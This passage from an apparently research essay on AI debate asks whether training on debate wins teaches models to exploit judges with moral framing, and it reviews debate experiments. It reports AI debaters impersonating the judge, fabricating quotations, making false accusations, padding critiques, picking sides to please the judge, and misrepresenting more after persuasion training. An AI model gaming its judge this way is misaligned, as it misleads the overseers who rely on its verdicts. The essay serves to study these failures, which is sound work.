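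Training on wins would favor any style that judges reward. A model attempts many debates, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of arguments that won. If winning arguments contain slightly more moral language, the model will use more of it, even if it has no theory of judges and no wish to mislead them. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar effect in AI systems that do research. When developers train such systems for human approval, the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no system is secretly working against them. For this reason, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats the claim that a system good at debate is mostly honest as a separate one that needs its own support.

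The opponent provides some protection, because it is also trying to win and will learn any reply that works. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that this protection can work but isn't enough on its own. In their debates, one player solves a mathematics problem and the other, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. In early runs, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long texts. They think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" unless developers restrict the players. They solved the problem by limiting critiques to 150 words.

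Moral language has no equally simple remedy. A program can count words, but a rule against moral language would also exclude sound objections, such as the one about applicants who stutter in City A. Avoiding moral questions altogether would defeat part of the purpose of debate, since Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks for which developers most need such methods.

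A model should learn a style more easily in training if that style works on nearly everyone. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over audiences and measured the side effects. In one small model's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by 57 percent after training with an audience described by biographies, but by only 8.5 percent when the descriptions were demographic. El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated marketing language has broad appeal, whereas some other tactics depend on details about the listener.

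Moral language may not have such broad appeal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models became less persuasive when told to appeal to moral values. If debate judges react the same way, training will discourage moral language, and debaters may learn to leave out sound moral objections too. That would also be a systematic error, and it would favor the software in City A.

### A model of the hiring verdict

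A simple model with invented numbers shows how a moral frame could reverse a verdict. When the debaters use a practical frame, a practical judge decides by comparing the expected consequences of the options. She gives audited use of the hiring software a score of 65 and the ban a score of 40, so audited use wins.

Now one debater argues that audited use also involves a moral violation, which the judge rates at 30, while the ban involves none. She multiplies the violation by a moral weight, w, and subtracts the result. Audited use now scores 65 − 30w, and the ban still scores 40. The ban wins when

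65 − 30w < 40, which means w > 25/30, or about 0.83.

The table adds full use without audits, with a practical score of 70 and a violation of 60.

| How the judge treats the violation | Full use | Audited use | Ban | Best option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ignores it (w = 0) | 70 | 65 | 40 | Full use |
| Gives it some weight (w = 0.5) | 40 | 50 | 40 | Audited use |
| Gives it more weight (w = 1) | 10 | 35 | 40 | Ban |
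| Treats any violation as disqualifying | Out | Out | 40 | Ban |

In the last row, the practical scores of the first two options no longer matter. Audited use could score 6,500 and the ban would still win. Ryan thinks people with moral convictions refuse compromises because they judge in this rule-like way.

A judge who gives discrimination a moral weight as high as 1 may have better values than one who ignores it. But the verdict becomes suspect if the judge gave it a weight of 0.5 when the debater spoke of error rates and raised that to 1 when the debater described the same errors as complicity.

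A moral frame could also lead the judge to count the same harm twice. Her practical score of 65 may already include a deduction for the qualified applicants the software would reject. She might then subtract 30 for the same harm because "error rate" and "discrimination" sound like separate drawbacks.

### How large the effect might be

The model does not include an estimate of how far a moral frame would move real judges. For a rough sense of scale, suppose that judges' leanings toward the ban follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that each judge chooses the ban if her leaning is above a certain point. A shift of 0.16 standard deviations toward the ban would then raise its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 56 percent, from 30 percent to about 36 percent, or from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

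The figure of 0.16 comes from the compromise game run by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, not from verdicts. It compares a moral message with a neutral description, whereas a debate would compare a moral frame with a practical one. The gap between those two frames in the game was only about 0.10, and a shift of that size would raise 50 percent to 54. The effect on real verdicts could be larger than either figure, zero, or in the opposite direction.

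Six percentage points would hardly matter in one debate but could matter over the many debates in training. The reward can also reflect shifts too small to change the outcome. Kenton and colleagues had their judge vote eight times on each solution and rewarded each player with its share of the votes, so a style that gained one extra vote would increase a player's reward even if the majority stayed the same.

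Irving and colleagues suggest reducing bias by taking a majority vote of several judges. This works if the judges have different biases, but it amplifies a bias they share. If each of 101 judges independently had a 56 percent chance of siding with the debater who moralizes, the majority would side with that debater about 90 percent of the time.

### Where moralizing should matter most

Moralizing should matter most when there is a middle option. In the model, audited use is the best of the three options for any moral weight between about 0.17 and 0.83. But if the judge treats any violation as disqualifying, audited use can never win, because audits reduce the violation without removing it. A compromise that removed the violation entirely could still win, so the danger is greatest for compromises that only reduce it.

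Close verdicts should also be easier to change. The moral weight needed to reverse the verdict equals the practical gap between the options divided by the difference in their violations. If the gap were 5 points instead of 25, a weight of 0.17 would be enough for the ban to win, but if it were 60, the ban would need a weight of 2. A strong practical case therefore protects audited use from a judge who weighs violations, but not from one who disqualifies options for them.

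A debater's character matters when the judge has to take the debater's word for something. Suppose the judge's own guess for audited use would have been 45, and she accepted 65 only because she trusted the debater who defended it. If an accusation of complicity led her to settle halfway between the two, the score would fall to 55, and a weight of just 0.5 would reverse the verdict. Experiments have shown that accusations of fraud make listeners discount a speaker's claims, but they have not tested accusations like this one.

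A judge who knows the debaters are copies of the same model has little reason to think either has the better character. But the accusation could still sway a human judge who felt that approving the software would make her share the guilt. She might choose the ban to avoid that guilt, even if she thought audited use would be better for applicants.

### How an opponent could reply

The debater defending audited use could restate the issue in practical terms, replacing "complicit in discrimination" with the number of qualified applicants whom each option would reject. In the model, this is an attempt to lower the moral weight. It might work, since practical messages reduced moral conviction in the framing experiments. But those participants had not read a moral message first, whereas the judge would already have heard the moral argument. The reply also would not help if the judge has already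 decided that violations are disqualifying, and it may make the debater sound indifferent to the people harmed.

Contesting the moral claim is more direct. If the debater shows that the violation is only half as bad as alleged, 15 instead of 30, the weight w needed for the ban to win doubles to about 1.67. Showing that the ban involves the same wrong is even better. If the ban's violation is 20, the ban wins only when w is above 2.5. If it is 35, audited use wins at any weight. This was the situation in City B, where staff screening discriminated more than the audited software did.

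This reply suits a judge who already sees the issue as moral, since people with moral attitudes respond better to moral arguments. But the debater uses limited turns on the violation instead of the benefits, and implicitly agrees that the violation is what matters. A judge who had seen the issue as practical might take this as confirmation that it is moral.

The debater could also moralize back by saying, for example, that the ban would betray the qualified minority applicants whom city staff turn away. This differs from contesting the claim because the aim is to make the ban look wrong, whether or not the original accusation was fair. Moralizing back can bring out a real harm that a practical debate would have missed, but it can also leave the judge with two accusations and no better idea of how to compare them.

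Finally, a debater could tell the judge what the other side is doing. The best evidence about this reply comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), where people judged debates in which one side used a manipulative style. Those who correctly identified that side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But only 30 percent identified it, and the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

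Manipulation may be harder to point out when it relies on a moral frame, because the debater may have said nothing false. Irving and colleagues would instruct judges to punish misleading behavior once the other player has exposed it, but someone who accurately describes a wrong is not misleading anyone. Debaters could also learn to answer any moral objection, even a sound one, by accusing their opponent of moralizing.

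### When both debaters moralize

If moralizing helps a debater win, both debaters will learn to do it, since they usually run on the same model. The table again uses the shift of 0.16 and assumes the two sides start even and benefit equally from moralizing. Each number is the ban's chance of winning.

| | Defender of audited use stays practical | Defender of audited use moralizes |
|---|---:|---:|
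| Defender of the ban stays practical | 50% | 44% |
| Defender of the ban moralizes | 56% | 50% |

Each debater does better by moralizing, whatever the other does. Once both do it, each has a 50 percent chance of winning again, so a developer who tracked only win rates would not notice the change.

But the judge would now be deciding a different question. If audited use has a violation of 30 and the ban has one of 20, giving violations more weight makes audited use's 25-point practical lead matter less, and above a weight of 2.5 the ban wins. If the judge disqualifies any option with a violation, both are out, and she would have to choose on some other basis, perhaps which accusation was more vivid.

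Moralizing is also likely to help the ban's defender more. The ban avoids the software's discrimination completely, so its defender can simply demand that the city stop discriminating. The defender of audited use has to argue that some discrimination by software is better than more discrimination by staff. That may be the stronger moral argument, but it requires the judge to compare two wrongs, and a judge who has come to see discrimination as disqualifying may refuse to compare them.

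### Testing for exploitation without an answer key

Nobody has an answer key for questions like those used by Carro and colleagues, so researchers need a way to define exploiting a judge that doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. One option is to compare the judge's verdicts when the same facts and reasons are presented in a moral frame and in a practical frame. The verdicts should match unless the moral frame adds a reason. Under this definition, a debater exploits the judge if its frame changes the verdict without adding a reason, whether or not the debater intended this.

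To apply the test to the hiring dispute, researchers would first list every consideration in the moral speech, including the harm to rejected applicants, which the original practical speech left out. Both versions would then have to include that harm. If the moral speech includes the claim that no benefit could justify the software, the practical version would have to include it too, in plain words, because a prohibition is also a reason. The versions would differ only in wording, such as "turns away qualified applicants from some groups more often" in one and "discriminates" in the other.

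Some cases will be hard to classify. For example, "discriminates" may imply that the difference is unjustified, which goes beyond the error rates. Researchers could ask people who don't know the study's purpose to list the reasons in each version, then revise the texts until the lists match. They could also record the judge's leaning after every statement and see whether it changes after one that adds no fact or reason. Irving and colleagues propose recording it this way to check whether a debate is converging.

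Liu and colleagues come close to this design. Their debates were about detective stories with known culprits, and the manipulations were logical fallacies, jargon, extra length and prominent early claims, not moral language. They applied each manipulation sometimes to the side that was right and sometimes to the side that was wrong. Their main result, a shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side, does not depend on knowing the culprit, so researchers could calculate the same measure for a policy question. But the longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason. A judge who responded to that reason was not necessarily making a mistake, so this manipulation would fail the stricter test.

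An AI judge may also give different verdicts on identical transcripts, so a single reversal between frames would be weak evidence that the framing affected the verdict. Researchers would need to compare how often the ban wins under each frame over many judgments. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 56 percent, a study would need about 1,000 independent judgments for each frame.

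When a judge fails the test, the wording affected at least one of her two verdicts, but the test cannot show which. The practical wording may have misled her by making a serious wrong sound like a technical problem. A judge can also pass the test and be wrong both times, for instance if she ignores discrimination however the debaters describe it.

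## What experiments with AI debaters and judges show

The experiment closest to the hiring dispute is the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, in which AI debaters argued about moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. Most other experiments use factual questions, so they resemble the hiring dispute less, but they can show how often judges are right and what misleads them.

### Debates about moral questions

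Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions. Most described a situation and asked for a choice, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Fifty asked for an opinion on a contentious subject, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

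This made the prior views more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the closest questions. Some of the remaining questions are easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they lack. A dispute like the one over hiring software, where slightly changing the weight of one consideration can reverse the answer, would be more likely to be removed.

The researchers then let a debater choose its side after reading a description of the judge, which they had written to clash with the debater's prior view. For example, one model had put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, so they described the judge as vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely switched without a description (p < .0001 for the difference).

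The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality and was told to be objective, so the switching shows how debaters adapt to an audience but not whether adapting works. A debater that picks its side to suit the judge might also pick its frame that way, for example by giving the moral speech for the ban to a judge known to care about fairness.

Each side in the debates had three turns of about 200 words. When both sides wrote at the same time, o3 won 80 percent of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61 percent against Claude Sonnet 4. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for their prior view than against it. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying, in the sense of defending something one does not believe, is harder than refuting a lie.

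Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' views on most questions, so a model arguing for its prior view was usually also arguing for the judge's. The judge chose the same side of a question in about 85 percent of its verdicts, whichever models were debating (the lowest possible figure is 50). Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own prior beliefs mattered a lot. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by recording the judge's view beforehand and looking only at questions where the judge and debater disagree.

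Speaking second also helped. In some debates the sides took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word. Each pair of models had 290 of these debates, and in five of the six pairs the second speaker won significantly more than the 145 or so expected from an unbiased judge. In the hiring debate, a defender of the ban who spoke last could accuse the other side of complicity when it could no longer reply.

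Debaters won more often when they argued for their prior view, but the quality of their arguments does not seem to explain why. Carro and colleagues had a GPT-5 model compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its prior view, and the model tended to rate the arguments against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

The study cannot measure accuracy, since its questions have no answer key. Neither the debaters' prior views nor the judge's consistency can replace one, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time and a judge can be consistently biased. The study also provides little evidence about compromise. Every question had two possible answers and no middle option, and most were moral questions from the start, so there was no practical version to compare them with.

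### Factual questions and prior beliefs

Factual questions let researchers count correct verdicts. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They recruited 507 people as judges and divided them among five experiments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Someone who believes this will probably accept the false statement that US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it limited an existing market.

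Each judge in the debate condition picked the statement that seemed true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Other judges took part in a consultancy, where one model argues unopposed for an answer and the judge can question it. The table shows some of the results. The AI judges in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
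|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

People corrected many of their mistakes when they heard both sides, but not when they heard only one. This supports debate, but less strongly than it appears to. Those who read debates began with accuracy below chance and finished only nine percentage points ahead of the consultancy group, who heard only one side. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few for a nine-point gap to be statistically significant by itself.

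In the weighted vote, more confident judges counted for more. The researchers calculated it from judgments they had already collected, not from a separate experiment. Confident answers were more often correct. After the debates, 74 percent of answers with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61 percent of all answers. Letting people discuss the question after the debate brought no further gain.

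Weighting judges' votes by confidence could backfire in a moralized dispute. People tend to experience their moral convictions as objective facts. In the third framing experiment by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, the moral message raised certainty more than the practical one did. A weighted vote might therefore give extra influence to judges persuaded by a moral frame, whether or not they were right.

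The AI judges had mixed results. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models already had the relevant facts, so a debate could add little. Debates reinforced whichever belief about the general topic the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold, true or false. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with a true belief and fell from 13 to 8 percent with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 4 to 20 percent.

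Panels of AI judges did not reliably solve the problem. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were about three times as likely as those in the majority to change their answer during discussion, and requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. But in panels of seven judges that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. If a moral frame misled most judges on a panel of copies of one model, discussion would probably lead the others to agree with them.

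Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which many people have strong prior beliefs. The human judges held either mainstream or skeptical beliefs, and some of the AI judges had personas that mirrored those beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, the AI judges with personas did better than the human judges and the AI judges without personas. The human judges gained less from debate than those in the 2026 study, who started out less accurate and so had more room to improve.

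These subjects are closer to a moralized dispute, since many people have moral views about mask mandates and climate policy. But a strong belief about a fact is not a moral conviction. A debate might persuade someone that masks work better than she thought without changing her belief that it is wrong to require them.

### What sways a model judge

Courts also have to choose between advocates on questions that divide experts. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed with one another. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The researchers then gave pairs of arguments to 20 AI judges, which differed in size and in how much they reasoned before answering. Each advocate argued for either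 side at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the advocacy made no difference.

With every judge, the stronger advocate won more often than the weaker one, averaging between 58 and 70 percent of the time across all pairs, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time. The order of the arguments also affected the outcome. Between 11 and 58 percent of the verdicts changed when the researchers repeated trials with the two sides in reverse order.

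Suttle and Lillis tested whether judges were responding to legal content or to rhetorical form. They had a model argue against itself, with one copy working from a summary of the arguments in the real case and the other from the facts alone. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but only one difference was statistically significant by itself. Content therefore seems to matter, but the researchers could not determine how much it mattered relative to form.

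Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The AI judges may have been responding to features that the graduates did not value.

A judge can also seem hard to sway because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, was among the judges least affected by the quality of the advocates. But it changed its verdict 58 percent of the time when the order of the arguments changed, and 82 percent of the time when it read an argument only for the side it had rejected. If a judge like this gave the same average verdict under a moral and a practical frame, that would not show it could resist moral language.

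None of these comparisons separates moral arguments from other kinds. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. One model spent ten rounds trying to change another's answers to 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about how to handle potentially unsafe requests. The persuader had to rely on facts and evidence in one condition and on values in another, for instance through moral reframing. The researchers measured how many answers changed and how far the listener's agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

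| Listener | Answers changed, information | Answers changed, values | Shift in agreement, information | Shift in agreement, values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 60.8% | 29.4 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 22.8% | 19.6 | 14.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 22.8% | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 41.7% | 18.8 | 21.5 |

Information changed more answers than appeals to values did in three of the four models, but appeals to values moved agreement further in three of the four. In the large experiments with British adults, information clearly worked better than moral reframing. One reason may be that Geng and colleagues used moral and safety questions, where an appeal to values is more obviously relevant than in a dispute about costs. The listener was also defending its own position, whereas a debate judge has none and compares two speakers.

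If the reward in training depends partly on how strongly the judge leans, a debater could get a higher reward by appealing to values, even if doing so made it win fewer debates.

### What debaters argue before and after training

A model that simply follows a debate prompt may not moralize much. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compared 30 evidence cards by students with cards that GPT-4o made from the same sources. To prepare an evidence card, college debaters choose key passages from a source, mark what they will read aloud and add a short summary of the argument.

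Appeals to shared emotions and universal moral principles appeared in 20 percent of the students' cards and 17 percent of the model's, a difference of one card. The model's cards more often used accepted facts (47 percent, compared with 20 percent of the students') and much less often used reasoning about cause and effect (37 percent, compared with 97 percent).

This is weak evidence about AI debate. The sources limited how much moral language either side could use, and Wu and colleagues did not measure whether using the cards helped anyone win a debate. GPT-4o also had not been trained on debate verdicts, and training can change how a model argues.

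Kenton and colleagues show how large that change can be in a study of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. In their baseline, which had no critic, a model solved mathematics problems and a weaker model judged the solutions. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to impersonate the judge in comments it added to its solutions. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent of the way through.

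Adding a critic largely prevented this. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and remained close to that level. Without a critic, it peaked at 72.6 percent. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Stable accuracy matters more than the slightly higher peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

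The critic's behavior was less encouraging. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only serious flaws, while another told it to make the strongest case against the solution. After training, critics with either version behaved the same way, rarely conceding and often quibbling over ambiguous wording. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes won a few, which was enough to raise the critic's reward. An instruction not to moralize might also stop working if moralizing won votes.

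With a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, although the solver also began to use capital letters and make accusations against the critic. In mathematics, a judge can still check such claims against the problem. Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgments may be different, because a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

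### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested how changing only an argument's wording, from practical to moral, affects the verdict on a compromise. The framing experiments measured willingness to compromise without anyone arguing the other side, and the debate experiments had an opponent but didn't offer a compromise as a possible verdict.

An experiment could combine the two. Researchers would write debates in which one side defends a ban on the hiring software in either moral or practical wording. Independent readers would check that both versions contain the same facts and reasons, as in the test for exploitation described earlier. The opponent's speeches would stay the same. The researchers would write several versions of each debate, so that the result did not depend on one well-written speech, and would vary which side spoke first.

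Half the judges would choose between the ban and the middle option, audited use. The other half would choose between the ban and full use without audits. All would also rate how strongly they leaned toward the ban, because a rating can show shifts too small to change the verdict.

Comparing the two halves would help show how the moral wording works. In the earlier model of the hiring verdict, audited use counted as a violation of 30 and full use as one of 60. If moral wording raised the weight on violations from 0.5 to 0.7, audited use would lose 6 points and full use would lose 12, so the wording should have a larger effect when there is no middle option. If it instead led judges to treat any violation as disqualifying, audited use would lose the advantage of being less harmful, and the wording's effects in the two halves should be more alike. A pilot study would have to adjust the facts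 so that both choices were close under the practical wording, or the comparison would be misleading.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.16 at the usual 5 percent threshold, the researchers would need the following number of judges in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.16² ≈ 613

The table gives the numbers for this and some other comparisons. The effect of 0.16 comes from the compromise game, where the gap between the moral and practical messages was only about 0.10, so the second row may be the more realistic target.

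| What the experiment should detect | Judges per group | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effect of 0.16 on leaning, one pair of options | 613 | 1,226 |
| Effect of 0.10 on leaning, one pair of options | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| Effect of 0.16 on leaning, each pair of options separately | 613 | 2,452 |
| Effects that differ by 0.16 between the two pairs of options | 1,225 | 4,900 |

These samples are much larger than usual in debate research. For their 2026 experiments with human judges, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized effect. With 200 judges, 100 for each wording, a study would detect an effect of 0.16 only about one time in five. Asking judges for their leaning before the debate as well as after it would reduce the number needed, by about a quarter if the two answers correlated at 0.5. But judges might then stick to their first answer to seem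 consistent.

After giving their verdicts, the human judges would answer the two standard questions about moral conviction. If the moral wording changed verdicts without raising conviction, it probably worked some other way, for instance by making the harm more vivid. A third group could read a neutral version of the case for the ban, to show which of the two wordings had moved the judges.

The calculation is different for AI judges, because asking one model about the hiring software 1,000 times would give a precise answer only about that model and that dispute. To draw a broader conclusion, researchers would need many disputes, each judged with both wordings and both speaking orders. If a model's leanings under the two wordings correlated at 0.8 across disputes, about 125 disputes would be enough to detect a shift of 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers should also replace some speeches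 with plainly bad ones to check that this changes the judge's verdicts. If the verdicts don't change, getting the same verdict under both wordings wouldn't be evidence that wording has no effect.
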